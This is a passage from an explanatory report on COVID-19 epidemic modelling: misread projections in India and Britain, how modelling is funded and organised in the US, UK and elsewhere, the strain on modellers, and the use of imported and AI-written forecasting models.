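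The second case, in India, did more damage. In October 2020 a scientific committee appointed by the Indian government reported that the epidemic had peaked in September and could fade to a minimal level by February 2021 if people kept taking precautions. Using a domestic model, the committee estimated that about 30% of Indians had already had the virus. It advised against new lockdowns of whole states or districts.

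Recorded cases in India fell from more than 90,000 a day to about 11,000 in February 2021. On 7 March the health minister said the country was in the "endgame" of the pandemic. Large election rallies and a religious festival with millions of pilgrims went ahead. By then, the wave that caused most of the year's estimated 2.4 million excess deaths had begun, driven largely by the new Delta variant.

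Blaming the model for all of this would be unfair, because the committee had made its projection conditional on precautions and could not have known about Delta. Politicians would probably have held their rallies anyway, since falling case counts also suggested that the epidemic was over. But a government committee had told them to expect that fall, which made it easier to mistake a lull between waves for the end of the epidemic.

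### Four causes of harm

The cases above involve at least four different failures, and better equations would prevent only one of them. People nevertheless often blame "the models" for the damage caused by pandemic decisions.

South Africa's intensive care projection is the clearest example of a wrong model, and even there the fault was in the inputs. Errors of this kind were common, but they often did less harm than their size suggests, because governments ignored the number, as in Sweden, or new data corrected it within months. India's mistake was more dangerous because officials who expect no further wave may not prepare at all, whereas preparing for too many patients wastes money.

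Two sound models were misread. England's worst-case scenarios of autumn 2020 were taken as forecasts, and the American estimate of 60,000 deaths was taken to hold even if the country stopped staying at home. The first misreading mostly damaged trust. Ferguson told the Hallett inquiry that critics came to portray modellers as "relentlessly over-pessimistic doom-mongers", which probably made the next warning less credible. The second may have led to deaths, because it made reopening look safer than it was. Clearer chart labels would help a little, but politicians who want a number to support their policy can ignore the labels.

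The failure to ask important questions probably did the most harm in Britain, where modellers did not study a lockdown in detail until mid-March 2020. The UK's four governments also failed to ask what would happen afterwards. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that none of them had a strategy for leaving the first lockdown or gave enough attention to the risk of a second wave. They had no excuse for missing that risk, since the simulations in Report 9 showed the virus returning whenever distancing ended.

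Epidemic models count infections, hospital beds and deaths but not lost schooling, lost income or loneliness, so they show the benefits of restrictions without the harms. Report 9 projected that closing schools and universities alone would prevent about 2% of deaths, or roughly 10,000. Britain has about ten million schoolchildren, so that is about one death prevented for every thousand pupils who miss three months of school. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is worthwhile, but a minister who sees only the 2% can't weigh the deaths prevented against the lost schooling.

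The UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticised all four UK governments for giving too little scrutiny to the effects of lockdown on children, workers and vulnerable people. The Scottish advisory group had no experts in health economics or ethics. In India, the lockdown left millions of migrant workers without wages or a way home, effects that a model of viral spread would not have shown.

Paton fairly complains that Hallett never weighs these harms against the lives saved. Weighing them would require a second model, of the economy or of children's education, and Panda's calculation shows that such a model can be wrong too. Economists would also have to compare each policy with what people would have done without it. Many parents were keeping their children at home before any government closed the schools, so the epidemic, rather than the lockdown, caused some of the lost education.

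## How epidemic modelling is funded

During an epidemic, governments need modellers to rerun the same analysis every week with new data. But much of the money for modelling comes from research funders, who pay teams to discover and publish something new, and few research grants cover this routine work.

No country appears to publish a total for its spending on epidemic modelling. Funding for British research comes from the UK government, the devolved administrations, universities, charities and industry, according to a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. A lecturer who models measles on a research grant, teaches half the week and advises a ministry without pay may be counted in several budgets, but rarely under "modelling". Figures exist for some agencies, centres and grants, but adding them together would be misleading because some overlap and others include spending on laboratories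 or data systems.

### What each kind of money buys

| Funder | What the money usually buys | What it seldom buys |
|---|---|---|
| Research councils | New methods, doctoral training, papers | Maintained code, weekly reports |
| Health agencies | Routine forecasts, answers to officials' questions | Research with no obvious use yet |
| Foundations | Large centres, global estimates, work on diseases they have chosen | Answers for one particular ministry |
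| Development donors | Projects and training in poorer countries | Permanent salaries |

Research council grants typically last three to five years, and the person who wrote the code often moves to another job when the grant ends. Reviewers look for new ideas, so writing a manual for a ten-year-old program does little to help win the next grant. This helps explain why CovidSim had no public specification or test plan in 2020.

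The need to publish in journals also affects what modellers produce. The study of 41 countries by Brauner and colleagues originally included an online survey about how much people disliked different restrictions, such as two weeks without bars or two months of compulsory masks. A government could have used it to weigh each measure's burden against its effect on transmission. Kulveit, who worked on the study, recalls that this version was hard to publish because reviewers could find so much to object to in the survey. The team removed the survey and published the rest in *Science*. A less prestigious journal might have accepted the whole paper, but fewer people would have read it.

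### Before the pandemic

Public Health England, the agency that dealt with infectious disease in England, had a budget of £287 million for 2019/20. Hallett compares this with the £37 billion, about 130 times as much, that the government allocated to NHS Test and Trace, the pandemic testing and contact-tracing service. The comparison exaggerates the neglect, because no country would keep a testing system of that size running between pandemics. The £287 million also paid for much besides modelling.

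Vallance told the inquiry that years of cuts to the agency's science budget must have limited what it could do in the pandemic. He added that outsourcing research to universities had left it with "restricted internal science and operational capability". He argued that a country should fund public health science as it funds an army, which has to be ready even when there is no war.

His criticism was about public health science in general. For modelling, the outsourcing had a clear benefit, because universities built groups that were among the best in the world. Imperial's group had long-term money from the Medical Research Council, a public funder, and in 2019 the charity Community Jameel helped found a second institute there. The drawback was that the government depended on people whose main job was research.

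The UK government controls most public research funding, while Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health policy. Research funders therefore had little reason to make sure that Wales or Northern Ireland had its own epidemic model, and neither had one in March 2020.

IHME depended unusually heavily on the Gates Foundation, which gave $105 million to help found it in 2007 and in 2017 promised another $279 million over ten years. IHME mostly studied the causes of death and illness around the world rather than epidemics. So when COVID-19 arrived, it had money, computers and many statisticians, but little experience of modelling transmission.

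Kulveit sees IHME's funding as a failure of careful philanthropy, since a foundation known for strict vetting had paid for a group whose forecasts probably misled governments. The criticism of the spring 2020 forecasts is fair, but the foundation had not chosen IHME for its skill at forecasting epidemics. The episode is better evidence that a large grant for one purpose lets an institution move quickly into other work, whether or not it is good at it.

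Modellers in poorer countries relied on small foreign-funded projects, which seldom paid to keep staff available to answer a ministry's questions.

### Emergency grants and unpaid work

Funders can shorten their procedures in an emergency. In 2020, the US National Science Foundation could award grants of up to $200,000 for a year without outside review. Such grants let existing teams switch to COVID-19 quickly, but they could not supply trained modellers where there were none.

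In Britain, Hallett writes, the scientists who advised ministers were "more often than not unpaid", so much of their advice cost the government nothing. Their universities effectively paid for their time, as did the funders of the research they put aside. As an illustration, if 50 modellers each gave half their time, and a full-time post cost £80,000 a year with overheads, their contribution would be worth £2 million a year. Real salaries and hours varied, but a national modelling effort can cost millions and hardly appear in a government's accounts.

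Unpaid work also affects who can take part. Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired the behavioural science group, told Hallett that only people who could free up a lot of time from their jobs and homes could contribute much. This probably favoured large, well-funded departments, where a colleague could take over someone's teaching. Money may partly explain why, as Danon complained, Imperial and the London School dominated the British committee.

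EpidemicForecasting.org found funding but could not accept it. A private donor had paid for its early work. Around June 2020, Kulveit's team wanted to build a public dashboard to warn Western countries of a second wave about three months ahead. It would have combined the team's estimates of how well each restriction worked with estimates of seasonal effects, and skilled forecasters would have predicted when governments would act.

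A large funder agreed to give about $100,000, but the University of Oxford could not accept the money in a way that would let the team hire the forecasters in time. The team then tried to receive it through a charity, but the funder could only give to charities it had vetted, and vetting one would have taken too long and cost too much for such a small grant. Funders within effective altruism did not provide the money either.

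Kulveit, who discloses a conflict of interest, thinks the dashboard would probably have been the best of its kind. There is good reason for doubt, since the international models that Friedman and colleagues tested were unreliable twelve weeks ahead. However, giving a rough warning that a wave was coming would have been easier than predicting its size, and $100,000 was a small price for an attempt.

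The rules that blocked the grant had reasonable purposes. Universities control how staff hire people because they are spending other people's money, and funders check charities to prevent fraud. But these checks cost nearly as much for a small grant as for a large one. If vetting a charity costs $20,000, that is 20% of a $100,000 grant but only 0.2% of a $10 million grant. In an emergency, funders therefore tend to choose institutions they have funded before.

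### American modelling budgets since 2021

The United States made the largest well-documented investment after the first wave. In 2021 Congress's pandemic relief law provided an initial $200 million for a new Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics at the CDC. In 2023 the centre set up Insight Net, a network of 13 funded partners, mostly universities, and announced up to $262.5 million for it over five years. According to the CDC's *Insight Net* page, the agency had awarded the partners more than $148 million by August 2026, which is roughly on schedule.

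CDC's *FY 2026 Operating Plan* shows that the budget line that provides the centre's regular funding fell from $55 million in fiscal year 2025 to $30 million in fiscal year 2026, which ended in September 2026. The line was cut by 45%, while the CDC's total budget fell by 0.2%. The line also pays for a data platform that the CDC uses in emergencies, so the centre's own loss could be larger or smaller than 45%.

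CDC's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriation Committees*, which sets out the president's budget request to Congress for fiscal year 2027, moves the centre and the platform into a larger programme for modernising public health data. It gives no separate sum for either.

| Budget line | 2025 | 2026 | 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting centre and emergency data platform | $55 million | $30 million | No separate sum |
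| Data modernisation | $175 million | $185 million | $280 million, including the line above |
| Influenza planning and response | $231 million | $231 million | $231 million |
| Emergency preparedness grants, mainly to states | $735 million | $735 million | $350 million |

The first two lines combined would rise by 30%, from $215 million to $280 million. Modellers could gain from that, since they need better data. But the CDC could spend the whole increase on data systems and let the forecasting centre shrink, and outsiders would find it hard to notice.

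Insight Net may depend on one-off funding. Its awards of $148 million over about three years come to nearly $50 million a year, which would have used up almost all of the centre's budget line even before the cut. Some of the money therefore probably came from the 2021 relief law. If so, the CDC will need a new source when the five-year agreements end in 2028.

The money has paid for much of the work that research grants leave out. Within two years, the partners had developed or adapted 155 tools and run 97 training sessions for more than 1,000 people. The number of tools is a poor measure because it includes tools that nobody used more than once. The measles simulator is better evidence. In 2025, a team built it with the health department in Austin, Texas, to show local schools how vaccination would affect an outbreak. Partners then adapted it in Utah to estimate the effect of quarantine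 and in South Carolina to model outbreaks in schools. Adapting the simulator was the cheapest way to help two more states, but a research council would have had little reason to pay for it.

In its budget request, the agency defends the forecasting centre on the grounds that "no market yet exists" for modelling outbreaks and explaining the results to states. The agency has an interest in making this argument because it is asking for money. The argument is sound for public forecasts, since anyone can use a forecast without paying once it is online, and a company would therefore struggle to recover its costs. It is overstated for tailored advice, which consultancies did provide during the pandemic.

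The newest programme, a CDC network of six centres, covers only influenza. *UT Launches New Flu Forecasting Center With Support From CDC* (Yarbrough, 2026) announced on 18 November 2026 that a team led by Lauren Ancel Meyers at the University of Texas at Austin had won a five-year agreement for one of the centres. The team will forecast seasonal flu and use simulations to compare strategies for a flu pandemic, including ways of using antiviral drugs while a vaccine is months away. The announcement gives no funding amount, so it is unclear whether the network makes up for the cut to the forecasting centre. Meyers also leads the Insight Net team that built the measles simulator, so not all six centres add a new team.

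An ordinary funding competition moves slowly. The CDC posted its call on 28 May and closed it on 30 June, according to Govly's *CDC Funding Opportunity for Influenza Modeling and Forecasting Research Network* (2026), a listing on a government-tenders site. Nearly six months passed between the call and the Texas announcement, although the CDC may have told the winners earlier. A competition that opened on 1 March 2020 and took as long would have ended in late August, after the first wave in most of Europe.

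### Wider cuts to health agencies

Separately from the cut to its modelling budget, the CDC as a whole has lost a larger share of its staff than of its funding. GPB (2026), Georgia's public broadcaster, reported that between a quarter and a third of CDC employees had lost their jobs by the end of 2025. The exact number is uncertain partly because the government repeatedly reversed its decisions. In one round in October 2025, it withdrew more than half of the dismissals across the federal health agencies, according to Axios' *CDC cuts put injury tracking and prevention in limbo* (2025).

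These losses matter to modellers mainly because of their effect on data. In September 2025, the health department indefinitely paused a CDC project that would have published real-time information on 127 diseases, according to Silencing Science Tracker's *HHS Indefinitely Pauses CDC Infectious Disease Data Project* (2025). Jennifer Layden, who had run the CDC's data office, said her team had lost many staff and could not replace them. The tracker classes the pause as censorship, but Layden's account suggests that staff shortages also made the work harder.

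A state can also gain modelling support while it loses the means to act on it. *The Cost of Cutting American Science*, from the Partnership for Public Service, reports that the federal government cancelled CDC grants during the Texas measles outbreak. At the time, the Insight Net team was building its simulator in Austin. The 2027 request would widen this gap by more than halving the preparedness grants, which help pay for the local staff who would respond to a forecast.

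Congress may not agree to this. It kept the CDC's total funding for 2026 almost level, although the president had asked for deep cuts for that year too.

### Canada, Britain and Africa

In 2021, Canada's public health agency and its research council for science and engineering gave C$10 million over two years to five new networks of university modellers. This was enough to bring people together and train students. But two years is shorter than a doctorate, and Canada had let an earlier network lose its links with public health agencies before COVID-19.

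In Britain, the research councils gave about £3 million to JUNIPER, a consortium of modellers from seven universities who were already advising the government. This was again a research grant, although it supported operational work. The more lasting change came in October 2021, when the UK Health Security Agency replaced Public Health England. The government described the agency as a "permanent standing capacity" against infectious disease. This capacity includes laboratories, surveillance and emergency planning as well as modelling, so the agency's total budget is a poor guide to how many modellers it can keep.

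Modelling in much of Africa is more exposed to decisions made elsewhere because foreign donors pay for so much of it. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in 2025. Britain, which paid for Ghana's COVID-19 modelling project, is cutting its aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027. These cuts are not specific to modelling, and some modelling projects may survive. But if a ministry loses foreign money and can't keep both its nurses and its modellers, it will usually keep the nurses.

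The CDC has also closed its offices in Angola and South Sudan and is due to close its Zimbabwe office, according to *Some CDC foreign offices shutting their doors*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. CDC offices abroad help countries investigate outbreaks and run laboratories. The 2027 request leaves the CDC's global health budget unchanged at $664 million but provides for 882 staff instead of 1,005. Years later, modellers could have less early case data from countries where fewer people collect it.

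### The argument over permanent funding

*A case for ongoing structural support to maximise infectious disease modelling efficiency* (2023), by modellers from Switzerland and Germany, argues that governments should pay for modelling between epidemics. It draws on the experience of several groups that advised on COVID-19 policy in the two countries. It calls for enough trained experts to keep improving the methods, lasting links between scientists and decision-makers, and agreed ways of sharing data.

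The groups would benefit from such funding, but experience during the pandemic supports much of their case. Only the first request needs a large salary budget. Links and data agreements cost much less, and they are very hard to set up during an emergency, as Ghana's project showed.

Capacity also declines without continued funding. In February 2020, a senior medical officer in Northern Ireland warned that the region's public health agency had less capacity than it had during the 2009 swine flu pandemic.

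The case against permanent funding is that serious pandemics are rare and modellers are expensive. A country of ten million people might employ five modellers for $1 million a year, including overheads. If a pandemic came once in 30 years, the country would spend $30 million to be ready for it. Hiring five modellers at twice the price for two years after the pandemic began would cost $4 million. The permanent team would therefore cost $26 million more, and some of its members would leave or lose touch with the latest methods before anyone needed them.

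Whether the team is worth its cost depends on what it achieves. If the country's national income is $100 billion a year and a lockdown reduces output by 10%, each day of lockdown costs about $27 million. The team would pay for itself if better advice shortened one lockdown by a day without causing more deaths. In a country with a tenth of the income, the team would have to shorten lockdown by nearly ten days. Salaries would be lower there, but there would be fewer trained people to hire, and the same money could pay for malaria treatment that saves lives every year.

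Nobody has shown that a permanent modelling team would save even one day. Several governments would probably have locked down at the same time even without a model. New Zealand is a difficult example for supporters of permanent funding because it kept deaths very low with simple models and little preparation. The more detailed modelling that Australia had prepared for is more useful for questions such as how to reopen than for the initial decision to lock down.

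Epidemic modellers have work to do between pandemics, and the case against funding permanent teams is weakest where it assumes otherwise. The CDC's forecasting centre has supported 19 outbreak responses since 2021, including for measles and Ebola. South Africa's modellers were planning HIV spending before they worked on COVID-19, and Australia's pandemic forecasts came from a program for seasonal flu. If routine work like this is worth most of a team's salary, being ready for a pandemic costs little extra, and if it isn't, the country has hired too many modellers.

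Governments already spend much more on other things they hope not to need. BARDA, the American office that develops vaccines, drugs and tests for emergencies, has a budget of about $1.8 billion a year, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, which is 60 times the 2026 budget line for forecasting. A large difference is reasonable because vaccines, unlike forecasts, can end a pandemic. But the objection to paying for idle capacity applies to both, and a small permanent team of modellers is one of the cheaper parts of pandemic preparedness, at least for a rich country. In poor countries, the case for a permanent team is strongest where the modellers can spend most of their time on malaria, HIV or measles.

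## Ways to organise national modelling capacity

A government that funds epidemic modelling must decide who will employ the modellers. It can hire them into its health agency, keep universities on standing contracts, bring the country's research groups together in a consortium, or rely on a service shared with other countries. Many governments combine these approaches.

### Four arrangements

A team inside the health agency is usually the fastest. Its members work near the people who collect the data, can see confidential records, and hear what officials are considering. They can also do the routine weekly work that research grants rarely cover. For example, CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists a flu model from the agency's own forecasting centre beside models from California's health department and several universities.

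A government that relies on an in-house modelling team loses independent advice. Civil servants can't easily publish a projection that embarrasses their minister, and a small team may have nobody to check its work. Such a team can fail without anyone outside noticing, for instance when budget cuts remove the two people who understood the code. It helps if the team publishes how its past projections compared with events. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* does this for the agency's August 2025 outlook. The combined peak in hospital admissions was within the expected range, but the individual diseases did not behave as CDC's experts had expected.

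Standing contracts with universities give a government access to more specialists than it could employ, and academics are freer than government staff to publish results the government dislikes. California's health department paid universities to work on the state's own questions. *Fostering public health and academic partnerships* describes how a modelling team inside the department passed its leaders' requests to the academics and summarised the results for the leaders. This is slower than asking in-house staff, and a group that hopes for another contract may hesitate to contradict the agency. The arrangement also fails when the money runs out, and California relied on emergency funding because state governments can't normally afford such contracts.

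In a national consortium, several groups can answer the same question and compare results, as the British committee did. Agreeing takes time, though it caused little delay in Britain. The usual weakness is that the members have other jobs and the consortium has no permanent budget. By the time Hadley and colleagues conducted interviews in 2023 and 2024, the formal modelling committees in New Zealand and South Africa had ended because nobody had found long-term funding. Canada, Kenya and South Korea had kept or adapted their systems.

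A regional or international service suits countries too small to keep a modelling team busy. Costa Rica's health ministry, for example, worked with academics and the Pan American Health Organization, according to *The utility of infectious disease modelling in informing decisions for outbreak response*. No single minister can put much pressure on a shared service's staff, but the service is slow to answer questions about one country and has to combine data that countries collect differently. Jit, Ainslie and colleagues recall in *Reflections On Epidemiological Modeling To Inform Policy During The COVID-19 Pandemic* that differences such as how countries defined a case often made model results hard to interpret.

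A modelling service shared by several countries is most likely to fail in a pandemic, when all its members need help at once. Ten small countries that share ten modellers can put all ten to work on one country's measles outbreak, but in a pandemic each country gets only one.

### Which tasks to keep in-house

Pung and Kucharski (2024), in *Building in-house capabilities in health agencies and outsourcing to academia or industry*, suggest dividing the work by type of task. The table summarises their main considerations, which are not fixed rules.

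| | Keep in the health agency | Give to universities |
|---|---|---|
| How often officials need it | Every day or week | Occasionally |
| Method | Established, with stable software | New |
| Complexity | Simple estimates, such as the incubation period | Scenarios with many unknowns, which several groups should model |
| Data | Records that could identify patients | Totals and anonymised data |

During the pandemic, academics did much of the work in the first column. Some produced reproduction numbers every week, which took them away from the research they were better at. Some critical tasks fell to people whose contracts ended mid-pandemic. Universities can also start work too late. Many studies of Zika in 2015–16 began after the local epidemics were over.

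These criteria can conflict, since a complicated question may also need patients' records. Pung and Kucharski point to OpenSAFELY, a British system that lets researchers analyse health records while protecting patients' privacy.

### From the first cases to the minister

Suppose a new respiratory virus appears in a country whose health agency has four modellers and standing agreements with three university groups. The country has 10,000 hospital beds it could use for the outbreak.

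| Day | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospitals and laboratories | Report the first 40 cases to the agency |
| 2–9 | The agency's modellers | Estimate the incubation period from patients' records, and find that cases double every four days |
| 9 | A civil servant who understands modelling | Turns the minister's question, "How bad will it get?", into "Will hospitals run out of beds if we wait a week before closing schools and banning large events?" |
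| 10–12 | The university groups | Project a peak demand of 9,000, 12,500 and 14,000 beds if the government waits |
| 13 | All the modellers | Compare assumptions and correct the lowest projection |
| 14 | The civil servant and government economists | Write one page on the likely effects and costs of acting now or waiting |
| 15 | The minister | Decides, and explains the decision to the public |

The meeting on day 13 matters most. The group with the lowest projection had assumed patients stay in hospital for six days, but the agency's records show an average of eight. Correcting this raises its projection from 9,000 beds to about 12,000, so all three groups now expect a shortage. A government that had only that group, and nobody to check its assumptions against hospital records, would have heard that its hospitals could cope.

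The minister could still decide to wait, perhaps because closing schools would do too much harm. At this rate of growth, a week's delay more than triples the number of infections. The civil servant should then tell the modellers what the minister decided and why, which British officials often failed to do in 2020. The agency's team updates the figures every week, while the universities move on to questions that take longer to answer, such as whom to vaccinate first.

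In Britain the route would be longer. Under the plans in the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026), the emergency committee COBR would manage the first phase. A taskforce in the Cabinet Office would then bring together the data and policy work, with scientific advice from SAGE and its sub-groups. By default, two Cabinet committees would oversee the response, one for strategy and one for operations. At each extra step, someone could catch a mistake or leave out a caveat.

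### Who explains the models

Hadley and colleagues use the term "translators" for people who put modelling results into language officials can use. Most of the countries they studied had someone in this role, like the civil servant in the example. In Australia, France, Kenya and South Africa, it was usually the most senior modellers. In Hong Kong it was an epidemiologist, in New Zealand the relevant chief scientific adviser, and in Canada the chief public health officer. Japan relied on its lead academic modeller, and Peru on a department director at its disease control centre.

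Senior modellers know a projection's weaknesses but may not be in the meeting where ministers decide, and the officials who are there may not notice when a summary omits something important. Britain partly avoided this problem because its officials had modelling experience. Hadley and colleagues see merit in having government staff translate modelling for decision-makers. However, Owek and colleagues had found that people in poorer countries preferred that scientists brief officials face to face, without a go-between.

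Even if one translator explains a model's results well, important information can be lost as other people pass them on. For example, a modeller may report that hospitals will probably need 5,000 beds but could need 12,000. The adviser's summary may include both numbers, but the minister's briefing may include only the first. Hadley and colleagues therefore want modellers to plan for their results being explained again at each level.

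Their other advice depends on how a country organises its modelling:

- **One small team:** give modellers secure jobs, train more of them, and use international networks where there is nobody to train them locally.
- **Isolated teams:** start working together informally. A shared committee also makes it easier for officials to find the modellers.
- **Several teams with several models:** pay for the system between emergencies, and share ideas with countries that have fewer experts.
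- **Modellers outside government:** find someone inside who will argue for using their work, and sign agreements before the next outbreak.

Every country also needs good access to data. Modellers should build links with whole departments, because a link with one official ends when that official changes jobs. They should also publicly check their past results to earn trust.

The advice is sensible, but it rests largely on what the interviewees thought had worked. Nobody has tested whether countries that follow it make better decisions.

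The interviews also show that few systems weighed the costs of restrictions. Modellers in New Zealand, Australia, Canada and Peru reported some work on costs or trade-offs, while those in Britain, Colombia and France reported none. OECD's *Strengthening Pandemic Preparedness and Response Through Integrated Modelling* calls for models that cover a policy's benefits, its costs and who bears them. A government that wants such models has to involve economists from the start.

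### How modelling changed during the pandemic

*Modelling practices, data provisioning, sharing and dissemination needs for pandemic decision-making* (van Kleef, Van Bortel and colleagues, October 2025) covers 66 studies by 11 institutions in Belgium, Britain, France and Italy. The institutions belonged to one EU-funded project on detecting outbreaks, and the modellers answered questions about their own work.

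| | January–June 2020 | July 2020–June 2021 | From July 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | 24 | 21 | 21 |
| Lacked some relevant data | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| Worked directly with health authorities | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| Reached them through advisory committees | 0 | 3 | 2 |

In the first period, most studies were about how the virus spread. In the second, more of them estimated the effects of restrictions, and in the third, vaccination became an important subject. Modellers continued to study the spread throughout, because new variants and growing immunity kept changing it.

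Modellers often lacked the data to answer these questions. They could usually get case counts quickly, but 23 studies lacked current data on contact between people, and 12 lacked surveys of attitudes and behaviour. The most common reason was that nobody had collected the data. Of the 24 studies that tried to anticipate the epidemic's course, 22 lacked some relevant data. Companies such as Google, Facebook and mobile phone operators filled some of the gaps with data on people's movements, so modellers depended on firms that could stop sharing at any time.

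Van Kleef and colleagues conclude that contact with decision-makers moved from informal networks to formal advisory roles, but their data support this only weakly. Just five studies reached health authorities through committees, and direct collaboration remained far more common throughout.

The modellers thought that 51 of the 66 studies had supported official recommendations, while a search of policy documents found citations to 34 of them. The difference doesn't prove that the modellers exaggerated, because advice given in a meeting leaves no citation. An official can also cite a study without having used it.

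### The people who did the work

Committees and contracts do not help if the modellers leave. *Improving modelling for epidemic responses* (Sherratt, Carnegie and colleagues, 2024) reports on a one-day meeting in March 2023 at which 27 people from the British modelling community reviewed their own experience. Of the 18 who answered a question about whether enough was being done to improve future responses, 17 said no.

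Many modellers had worked on short contracts. Universities gave them little credit for software or policy reports, and some could not mention their work because the reports were confidential. People at every level described exhaustion, and some described depression and anxiety. Teams often relied on one or two people for a key task, and those people were too busy to train newcomers even when there was money to hire them.

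The group's priorities were:

- proper credit for emergency work
- regular exchange between universities and health agencies, including joint posts
- stable, well-staffed teams with psychological support
- more openness about how evidence reaches decision-makers
- better working conditions

Most participants came from London and the south-east, and few people who had left the field could attend, so Sherratt and colleagues think their account may be too mild. But people with complaints may have been more likely to give up a day to discuss them.

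The government's March 2026 response deals with part of this. By 2027 the government will update the terms for SAGE's participants and write guidance on when to compensate universities, other institutions and companies whose staff spend a long time advising it. Compensation could help smaller universities take part, but it would go to the employer, so a junior modeller could still be on a contract that ends mid-pandemic.

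The Cabinet Office also promises that during 2026 it will refresh its register of experts and improve how it selects them, but it describes open calls for applicants only as a longer-term ambition. The Inquiry had asked for routine publication of technical advice at the earliest opportunity, but the government says it will publish SAGE's papers and minutes "as and when appropriate", which leaves future ministers a lot of discretion.

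### When a foreign model is the sensible choice

Modellers in the European survey considered 64 of their 66 studies applicable to other places, and 43 of them applicable worldwide. Their methods often do apply elsewhere, but they were probably too optimistic about their results.

Very small countries have the strongest case for importing models, partly because they have too few cases to learn from. If 2,000 people on an island catch a virus and ten die, the fatality ratio is 0.5%, but chance alone gives a 95% range of about 0.2% to 0.9%. An estimate from a larger country, adjusted for age and hospital care, may well be more reliable than the island's own. A permanent team of modellers would also have little to do there in most years.

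Larger countries also have good reasons to import a model. At the start of an epidemic, a foreign projection can at least show whether the threat is serious. Later, a country with one team can use a foreign model as a second opinion. In Europe, for example, it could consult RespiCast, a website run by the EU's disease control agency. Van Kleef and colleagues list RespiCast among the new shared services.

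An imported model is a poor choice when the answer depends on local behaviour, such as whether families will keep children apart after schools close. It may also leave out border closure, the most important decision for an island.

### Forecasting models written by AI

AI may soon make programming a minor obstacle. Google has built a system that writes forecasting programs, scores them on past data and keeps improving the best ones. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) reported an average error score of 26 for COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season, against 29 for the CDC hub's ensemble. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, traced virtually all of this advantage to corrected data that human forecasters did not have at the time. Where the latest figures were hardly revised, the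 system and the ensemble performed equally well. A revised system then competed in real time in 2025–26. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, found that it matched or beat the CDC hubs' ensembles for flu, COVID-19 and RSV, another respiratory virus. Bracher and Funk confirm that it topped the leaderboards for all three.

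AI agents can also run scenario models from a description in ordinary language. In *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents*, Gozzi, Cattuto and Vespignani (2026) tested software for this in 50 sessions and found that it made most tasks cheaper than letting the agent program directly. They warn that agents may choose parameters that look plausible but are invalid, so the software rejects values outside a permitted range. This check would probably not have caught South Africa's fatality error of 2020, because the number was reasonable but was applied to the wrong people. Catching that error takes someone who knows where the data came from. A minister can't hold a program responsible for a wrong forecast. The American forecasts also depended on regular hospital counts from every state, which many countries don't have.

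### The minimum local skill

Even a country that imports all its models needs at least two people who can question them, since one will eventually fall ill or change jobs. Neither has to be able to write a model from scratch, but between them they should be able to:

- turn a minister's decision into a question that a model can answer
- replace the model's population, ages and hospital capacity with local figures
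- recognise what the country's records miss, such as deaths at home
- check a result roughly by hand
- explain the uncertainty, and advise against using an unsuitable model

A rough check of an imported model can be very simple. On an island with 100,000 mostly young people, an R0 of 2.4 means that about 88,000 would catch the virus if nobody did anything. With a fatality ratio of 0.25%, about 220 would die. If the model projects 900 deaths, it implies a ratio of about 1%, which would suit a much older population, so its users may have forgotten to change the age structure.

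Many countries lack even this much skill. OncoDaily's *COVID-19 Exposed a Critical Gap Between Epidemic Forecasts* summarises a 2026 study by Christen and colleagues of 143 people in 46 countries. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, 47% of respondents said their colleagues did not understand modelling methods, compared with 3% in high-income countries. The 3% looks too low, given how many British officials struggled in 2020.

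Teaching someone to question a model takes much less time than teaching them to build one. Hadley and colleagues mention a Spanish-language online modelling course that has trained many people across Latin America and the Caribbean. A health ministry could send two of its statisticians on a course like this long before it could set up a modelling team.
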